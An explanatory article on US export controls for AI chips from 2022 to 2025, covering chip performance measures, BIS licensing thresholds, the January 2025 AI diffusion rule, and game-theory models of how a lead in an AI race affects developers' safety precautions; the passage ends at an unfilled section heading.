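# The loosening of US AI chip export controls from 2025 and its effect on the US–China AI race

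## AI chips and US export controls up to 2024

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China, and the department refuses by default. The rules cover the processors, mostly from the American company Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models. They also cover the machines and memory that Chinese companies would need to make substitutes. Officials said the rules were meant to slow China's military modernisation and keep an American lead in the technology.

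In 2025 the second Trump administration began loosening the controls. It withdrew a planned worldwide licensing scheme and let Nvidia sell a weakened chip, the H20, to Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. In December it announced similar terms for the much stronger H200. The Chinese government discouraged many of the purchases. Analysts disagree about how far these decisions narrowed the gap between the US and China in compute (the computing power available to train and run AI models) and model quality, and about whether that gap affects the risk of an AI catastrophe. Much of the argument depends on a few facts about chips and a few numbers in the regulations.

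### Why AI needs so many chips

Running an AI model takes a very long series of multiplications and additions. Developers store what the model has learned as billions of numbers, called parameters, and the hardware produces an output by multiplying large grids of these numbers (matrices) by the numbers that encode the input. Each entry of the result can be calculated separately, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) contain many such units because engineers first built them to draw images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia later added circuits used only for matrix calculations. The first version, in 2017, could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add operations.

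One such chip is still far from enough for training, which sets a model's parameters by running through an enormous body of text or other data and adjusting them a little after each batch. Nvidia's H100, its best chip of 2022, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for this work. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a US rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of an unpublished model's parameters. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days, though no real cluster sustains peak speed. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put the growth in compute for a leading training run at 4.2 times a year since 2018.

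Running a finished model, called inference, is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes that can move between memory and processor each second, rather than by arithmetic speed. A chatbot produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every fragment. It does little arithmetic with each number, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. If a model's parameters fill 50 gigabytes, an H100, which has a bandwidth of 3,300 gigabytes per second, can read through them 66 times a second. A single user's answer therefore cannot grow faster than 66 fragments a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

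Memory bandwidth limits training much less, because the chip processes many examples each time it reads the parameters, so calculation speed matters most. This is only a rule of thumb. Companies that serve many users at once also use each reading for many answers, which makes calculation speed important there too, and training also suffers when memory is slow. According to McGuire, training needs both kinds of speed, while memory bandwidth is often more important for running models.

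The usual remedy for slow memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. Nvidia has used it in data-centre chips since 2016. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of these chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. HBM is also difficult to make, and a shortage of it later limited the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

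A third speed, how fast chips exchange data, matters when thousands of them train one model together and must constantly share results. Nvidia's own links move 900 gigabytes per second in and out of an H100, compared with 64 for PCIe 4.0, the common industry standard.

### TPP and the H100-equivalent

US regulations express a chip's speed as total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

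TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Manufacturers already count that way in their data sheets, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits. For the H100 this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824.

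Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100's Hopper generation, have circuits for 4-bit numbers, so their legal TPP is higher than their 16-bit score.

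The formula for total processing performance (TPP) does not include memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so both chips have a TPP of about 15,800, even though the H200 is clearly better.

Analysts usually add up a country's chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed by that of one H100. The B300, a Blackwell chip with a 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second, counts as about 2.5. The H20 has a TPP of roughly 2,370 and counts as 0.15. That figure fairly reflects what the H20 can do in training but greatly understates its value for running models, the work it does best, because its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's. An H20 could read through the parameters of the 50-gigabyte model 80 times a second, compared with 66 for an H100.

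For Chinese chips, TPP can instead overstate performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a 16-bit speed of 752 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,032, or 0.76 of an H100's. But according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tested the chip and got about 60 percent of the H100's performance. That figure is imprecise because it depends on whether DeepSeek compared the chip with the H100's advertised speed or its real speed, which is only 70 to 75 percent of the advertised speed in independent tests.

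### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Its list of controlled goods has had a separate entry for AI chips, 3A090, since October 2022. If a product meets an entry's technical description and the entry requires a licence for the destination, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other government departments before deciding.

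BIS reviews licence applications under published policies. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, which has been the stance for advanced AI chips bound for China, it refuses by default. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in 2023 that it could still approve individual applications even under this presumption. That discretion is much of the reason the government could reverse course in 2025 without a new law.

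US export controls also have to reach beyond the US, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, software or equipment. The rule bars TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. But the controls do not cover remote use, so a Chinese company that may not buy an H100 can still legally rent time on one in a data centre abroad.

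### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built the October 2022 rule around Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure that later became total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, met both thresholds, as did the new H100. The same package restricted equipment that Chinese factories could use to make comparable chips.

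The controls covered only chips that exceeded the limits on both processing speed and link speed, so Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two. It released the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links but undiminished processing speed. It cut the A800's link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and also slowed the H800's. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,824, more than three times the limit. Slower links hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek used H800s for the language model that made it famous.

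BIS closed this route in October 2023, saying that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It dropped link speed from the test. From 17 November 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one fast processor into several small ones, each under 4,800, for the buyer to combine. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher.

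Below that, a middle band covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China without a licence if they first notified BIS, which had 25 days to object. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt if their TPP was under 4,800.

The H20 fell just below the thresholds in the 2023 rule. To avoid even the notification requirement, a chip needed a TPP under 2,400 and a density under 3.2. At the H20's TPP of about 2,370, staying under the density limit takes at least 740 square millimetres of silicon, which is very large for a chip that slow. Nvidia used the H100's design, which was already large enough, and switched off most of its computing capacity. This cut the TPP by 85 percent without changing the area. The rule set no limit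 on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 fast HBM. The resulting chip was poor for training models but very good for running them. Nvidia announced it in November 2023, together with two lesser chips, the L20 and L2.

In December 2024 BIS imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all of China and extended the foreign direct product rule so that they covered South Korean manufacturers. It also tightened restrictions on chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names firms that exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to. The HBM control was aimed at Chinese chipmakers, who needed the memory for their own processors. It applied to HBM sold separately, not to the memory inside a finished H20, so Nvidia could keep selling that chip.

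Seven chips recur in the events from 2025 on.

| Chip | TPP (16-bit speed × 16) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 15,824 | 1.0 | 3,300 | Under licence since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 (Hopper) | 15,824 | 1.0 | about 3,300 | Free of licence until the October 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper) | about 2,370 | 0.15 | about 4,000 | Free of licence until April 2025; first licences in August 2025 |
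| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | about 15,800 | 1.0 | about 4,800 | Presumption of denial; case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Nvidia B30A (Blackwell) | about 20,000 | about 1.3 | about 4,000 | Designed for China; Trump declined to allow sales in 2025 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 2.5 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 0.76 | 3,200 | Chinese chip; no US export licence involved |

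Under the limits BIS set in January 2026, chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Covington, 2026). The H200 meets both limits. The B30A would too if only its 16-bit speed counted, but its 4-bit circuits raise its legal TPP above the limit.

At the end of 2024, the H20 was the best AI chip that a Chinese company could lawfully buy from Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia processors legally reached China that year, most of them H800s and H20s, while smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of more powerful ones. Presumably few of the million were H800s, because their sale had needed a licence since the previous November. A million H20s have about as much computing power as 150,000 H100s. McGuire estimates that a single American data centre, the Colossus site of Elon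 Musk's xAI in Memphis, had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s in late 2025. In memory bandwidth, however, a million H20s match 1.2 million H100s.

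## Why the United States wanted a lead: policy and race models before 2025

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy behind the first chip rules three weeks before they came out. He spoke on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security. In his *Remarks at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022), Sullivan said that the US had until then used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies. He argued that this approach no longer suited the times, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, on which many other technologies depend.

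Under a sliding scale, the limit on what a competitor may buy rises as the best products improve, so the competitor stays roughly the same distance behind. The October 2022 chip rules set a fixed limit instead. BIS kept the main threshold at 4,800 TPP when it rewrote the rules a year later, and Nvidia's later B300 has more than eight times that. As long as the limit stayed the same, each new Nvidia generation would widen the gap between what American and Chinese companies could legally buy.

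Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that officials behind the older policy had thought of China as a copycat a few steps behind in the same race, and had expected the American lead to last without much effort. His 2022 speech also proposed a more aggressive use of export controls, which he said could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. He said the controls on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

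### What a lead was supposed to buy

Officials and researchers hoped a lead would bring military advantage, influence over rules, and time for safety work. A lead can bring one of these benefits without the others.

Military advantage was the plainest reason for wanting a lead. Sullivan said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation, and he expected new technologies to produce new military and intelligence capabilities. SCSP warned in the report it released at the summit that losing the technology competition would leave the US with a smaller industrial base, a worse geopolitical position and less military advantage.

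Influence over rules concerns whose technology other countries use and on what terms. In his 2021 remarks to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Sullivan said his fears about strategic competitors included surveillance systems that condition people's behaviour at scale and control of supply chains that a government could use for coercion. In the 2022 speech he described a US–EU council set up to shape rules for new technologies, partly through the bodies that write technical standards. This influence depends on other countries buying American products, so refusing to sell can weaken it even while protecting the military advantage.

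The idea that a lead gives developers time for safety work comes from researchers who worry about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. The 2022 speech does not mention it. Testing a powerful system and correcting its faults takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind may decide to skip some of that work. One that is far ahead can accept the delay. On this view, a lead is valuable because the leader can give up part of it, whereas a government that wants a military advantage has every reason to keep all of it.

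### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the safety argument into a simple game-theory model. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety).

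In the model, precaution slows a team down. Each team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's precaution is s, the AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

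Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the difference between the best team and the second-best Δ. The follower can overtake only if it is less careful than the leader by more than Δ. So if the leader's precaution is s, the follower has to go just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff from doing so is about s − Δ. If it stays behind and lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

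s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing the race, so it sets its level of caution at Δ/e, or at 1 if its margin Δ is larger than e. The chance of a disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is larger than e.

Suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the follower's is 0.9, a margin of 0.1. If the leader chose a fairly careful precaution level of 0.5, its score (capability minus precaution) would be 0.5. The follower could then win with a precaution level just under 0.4, which would be worth about 0.4 to it, against 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 if it let the leader win. It would overtake, and the leader would have to lower its own precaution in response. The leader can stop at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, because the follower would then need to go down to 0.025 to draw level, which is worth exactly as much to it as letting the leader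 win. The leader wins, and the chance of a disaster is 87.5 percent.

If the follower is at 0.4, the margin is 0.6, and the same calculation gives a precaution level of 0.75 and a 25 percent chance of disaster. At a margin of 0.8 or more, the leader can be completely safe, because even a follower that took no precautions would gain nothing by overtaking.

| Margin over the second team | Disaster at enmity 0.4 | Disaster at enmity 0.8 | Disaster at enmity 1 |
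|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 40% |

None of these percentages is an estimate of real risk. Nobody knows how to convert a number of chips, or a lead of some months, into a margin on this scale. If anything carries over to the real world, it is the direction of the effect and its dependence on the ratio of margin to enmity.

Export controls could plausibly change both numbers in that ratio at once. If a control widened the margin from 0.3 to 0.4 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 25 to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity reduces risk in every case they examined, and they suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

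### More rivals and more information

With more teams in the race, the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average margin between them is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. If μ and enmity are both 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, extra teams make the race safer because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

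In the model, the leader's precaution depends on its margin over the second-best team, whatever country that team is in. If the two best developers are both American, slowing the Chinese ones leaves that margin unchanged. However, the model assumes the same level of enmity between all teams, and an American company might mind losing to a Chinese company more than to another American one. In that case, a Chinese developer could limit the leader's precaution even if it were further behind than the American runner-up.

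A high μ means that differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by taking risks, which lowers the danger in every case. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for nobody to take any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology mostly determines μ, though researchers might favour approaches in which carelessness adds little speed.

Their most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero when neither team knows either's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both.

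A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, sees little point in cutting corners on safety, since it may be well ahead or hopelessly behind. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, so a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also cut corners, and such close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. This makes public capabilities more dangerous than private ones, but the order can reverse. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public.

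### Luck, and a loser that can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability. If k is each state's capability minus its precaution, then

P(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage counts. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 99 percent of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model reproduces the result of Armstrong and colleagues, and the follower's precaution is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, the follower is only a fifth as careful as the leader, so a follower that won such a race by luck would be much more dangerous than the leader.

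Low decisiveness makes the race safer in most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues examined, because cutting corners gains a competitor little when the outcome depends so much on luck. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. Once the US could forecast how long the remaining work would take, it spent heavily to finish faster. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

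Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6, and safer when it was below. Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a state may wrongly believe it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them by 1959. The US built more missiles in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the US had more than a thousand.

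Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems to describe AI better, since a developer that comes second can still train, test and release a dangerous system. The change raised the total risk in their model, because the loser tends to be less careful and each side has less reason to take precautions when the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway.

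### The frustrated laggard

The models so far have one round of choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time and reaches a different conclusion about a gap between the competitors. Two states slowly learn about a technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or use a more or less powerful version of the technology. Using a version at the limit of the state's knowledge makes it more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level, a state can use the technology without risk, so it can benefit from waiting.

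A state that is behind in a technology race must choose between learning more and gambling on the technology it has. In one example from a paper by Stafford and colleagues, a state that uses the best version it can build causes a disaster in 11 percent of attempts. If it first catches up by one level, it can use an equally powerful version with a risk of 1 percent. The paper found that the follower waits if enmity is moderate, or if its present technology gives it little chance of winning. A gap is safer than a tie in those conditions. If enmity is high and the follower's technology gives it a good enough chance of winning, it gambles, and the race is then safer when the two states are level.

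Their model also suggests that more time for safety work does not always help. In an example with low enmity, if a full-power attempt carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, then in the safest equilibrium neither state uses the technology while one is behind. If researchers reduce that risk to 16 percent, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall chance of a disaster rises. A larger reduction would lower the overall chance again. Stafford and colleagues concluded that it may sometimes be better to withhold safety findings about weapons until they would reduce the danger substantially.

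### Cheaper compute for the follower

Capability in these models includes compute, so a policy that lets the follower buy better chips reduces the leader's margin. In the 2013 model, a smaller margin can only raise the risk of disaster. In the worked example, a policy that lifted the follower from 0.4 to 0.9 would raise that risk from 25 to 87.5 percent, unless it also lowered enmity. With a frustrated laggard, the effect depends on how far behind the follower starts. Chips could tempt a rival that had been too weak to compete to gamble, while further chips that brought it level might make it more patient. Stafford and colleagues did not recommend that outsiders try to widen or narrow the gap. They thought reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from using the technology might be more effective.

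Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the price of compute directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The chance of winning is the developer's share of everyone's total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster rise with the compute it spends on safety and fall as its system becomes more powerful. How steeply they fall is the "safety tax", θ in the equations. Jensen and colleagues use α for how fast safety improves with compute and β for how fast performance does. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

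c^(α − θβ).

With α and β both at 0.5, doubling compute lowers those odds by about 16 percent when θ is 1.5 and raises them by about 19 percent when θ is 0.5. Among identical developers, cheaper compute therefore makes the race more dangerous only if θ is larger than α/β, meaning that the cost of keeping a system safe grows quickly enough with its power.

In the case closest to chip sales, Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one of which gets twice the performance from its compute, and halved the price of compute for one or the other. With a steep safety tax, cheaper compute for the weaker developer narrowed the gap, and both cut corners on safety. Helping the stronger one was less harmful, though giving no subsidy was sometimes best. When the safety tax was low and either developer could cause a disaster, it was better to help the weaker one, because it then had less need to skimp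 on safety to keep up. A very large subsidy to either developer made the race almost perfectly safe, since the other had no hope of competing.

The model fits the US and China only loosely, because Chinese companies lag in the amount and quality of compute they can buy, which is different from getting less out of each unit. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computer for many settings but did not prove them, and they had little evidence on how safety improves with compute. Their results favour keeping chips from the follower if the tax is steep, but can favour selling if it is low.

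Knowing which developer is more careful is also not enough to decide which one to subsidise. When the developers differed only in how bad they considered a disaster, it was often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer could then spend more on safety, and the more careful one did not cut as many corners in response.

All of these results depend on a prize for finishing first. If AI has no finish line, and developers earn more the better their systems are, a leader may hurry even with no rival close behind. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that even a huge advantage need not make developers safe if they value having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. The benefit of extra time also depends on the leader choosing to spend it on precaution. In the models, developers do this because they fear a disaster, so a company that underestimated the danger would spend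 less time on precaution.

The models also take the follower's resources or abilities as given, apart from what it learns by chance or buys, but real followers adapt. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers copied online repositories of language-model software to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per repository for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute after the 2022 controls. These are correlations, and other causes may have contributed. But if controls push Chinese companies towards open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the controls may also add teams to the race.

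The models mostly leave out what the leader might ask for in return for its chips. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a bargain of this kind. The leader shares some of its other technology, and the follower agrees to stay out of the dangerous race. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has a reason to offer this as long as the two are not too close in capability. Selling chips without such a promise gives the follower compute and leaves it in the race.

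## The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal, January to May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule. It set terms for almost every country wanting American AI chips in large numbers, whereas earlier controls had covered China and several dozen other countries. The rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was and what security it promised. It also applied export controls to the trained parameters of AI models, known as weights, for the first time. The Federal Register published the rule on 15 January, and exporters had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May.

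### Three groups of countries

The rule kept the existing definition of an advanced chip, which for most purposes meant a TPP of 4,800 or more. It sorted buyers worldwide into three groups.

The allied group was the US and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could buy chips without a licence if their ultimate parent company was also in the group. They also had to certify that they would not pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model whose weights fell under the new control.

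The embargoed group had 25 destinations by the law firm Steptoe's count, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these destinations and for companies with a parent in one of them, wherever the companies themselves operated.

All other countries were in a middle group of about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It also included Poland, Portugal and the other European Union members outside the allied list, which had only ten of the EU's 27 members.

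### The caps on chips

For each middle-group country, BIS set a ceiling of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 together, counting every chip it licensed. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the ceiling came to

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rounded this to 50,000 advanced GPUs. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its ceiling and refuse applications after that. The ceiling was the same for every country, so India could license no more than Luxembourg. It was set in TPP rather than in number of chips, so it would have allowed fewer of the newer, faster chips, including at most 19,750 B300s.

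Small orders did not count toward the country caps. A buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. At peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost two years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

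The national ceiling was looser than it looks, because a country that put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have finished such a run in about 23 days at peak speed, or perhaps two months in practice. But BIS set the ceiling expecting leading developers to make their training runs several times larger each year, and it wanted middle-group countries to be able to build any model short of the newest ones.

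A government could up to double its country's ceiling by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Companies could get far more by qualifying as trusted data centre operators.

### Trusted data centres

BIS offered two kinds of trusted status. One, the "national" validated end user, was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. Approved companies received a separate allowance in each country where they ran data centres, and their chips no longer counted towards that country's ceiling. To qualify, a company had to accept requirements listed in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. These included FedRAMP High, a demanding security standard that US agencies use for cloud services, and checks on ownership, staff and supply chains.

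| Buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any single buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| All licensed buyers in one country | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, after an agreement between governments | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One trusted national company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
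| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS chose the company allowances to match clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. The allowances were set to grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, slower than the 4.2-fold annual growth McGuire found in leading training runs, although runs can also grow by lasting longer.

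Companies from the allied group could apply for "universal" status, a single approval that covered their data centres worldwide. Companies with this status could keep no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the US. A company like Microsoft or Google with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's national ceiling, but would need at least four middle-group countries to place the full 250,000 it was allowed outside the allied group. This gave American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local ones, which had to share the national ceiling until they earned trusted status.

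### The control on model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's consent and can remove its safeguards more easily. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a presumption of denial for destinations outside the allied group. Companies from the allied group could still store such weights in middle-group countries if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips.

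The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was strict because a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model's full abilities, and nobody could then stop further copying. It used training compute as the test because compute tends to rise with performance, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were exempt too, because nobody would need to steal them. The control would therefore have loosened whenever a developer in any country, including China, published a stronger open-weight model. The rule also let foreign customers keep using closed models over the internet.

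### The argument over the rule

BIS began its case for the rule with smuggling. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where most sales needed no licence. BIS therefore knew little about where chips went after they left a factory in Taiwan. A worldwide licence requirement would have let BIS see who was buying and attach conditions to sales. But the rule exempted small orders, so a smuggler could have set up ten companies and ordered 1,700 chips for each. The direct-shipment and notice requirements would have made this harder, but BIS would still have had to check thousands of certificates from buyers it knew little about.

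The caps also indirectly restricted rented compute. The rule did not forbid Chinese developers from renting chips in Malaysia, but it limited the size of data centres there unless their owners accepted security conditions. In allied countries, the certificate barred buyers from renting outsiders, including Chinese ones, enough compute for the largest training runs.

The rule's broader purpose was to keep the largest clusters in the US and allied countries. BIS argued that this would lower the risk of theft. It also argued, as Sullivan's 2022 speech had not, that a staged release would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread around the world. This extended the safety argument for a lead to friendly countries as well as China, though the rule did not require US developers to spend the time on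 safety.

Opponents complained first about the burden. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" when withdrawing it. The White House fact sheet had already said that the overwhelming majority of orders would fall under the 1,700-chip exemption, and BIS had estimated only about 800 additional filings. But that estimate leaves out most of the work. Sellers would have had to collect certificates, add up TPP by customer and country, and in some cases rebuild data centres to a government security standard. American companies were divided. Steptoe noted that several prominent AI and technology firms had publicly criticised the rule while other AI companies supported it.

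The diplomatic complaint was stronger. BIS said when it announced the withdrawal that the rule had created tension with countries it relegated to "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Even governments with close defence ties to the US, such as Poland's and Israel's, had to sign an agreement to double their allowance. Defenders could say that any such list has to draw a line somewhere and that this one gave countries a way to get more than the default. No government had done so by the time of the withdrawal, although the rule was only four months old when BIS stopped applying it. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations from that July, shows an empty list of countries with a higher allowance.

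Critics also predicted that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, they feared that competitors would fill the gap left by American companies and eventually match them. In 2025 this argument was weak for immediate sales, because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory and had few good chips to spare, but it was stronger for the longer term. A country planning data centres for the 2030s had reason to worry about relying on American suppliers if Washington might cap its purchases, and foreign customers would have helped pay for Huawei's next chips. The strength of the longer-term argument depends on how soon Chinese companies could export in volume, which the two sides disputed.

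### The withdrawal and the three guidance documents

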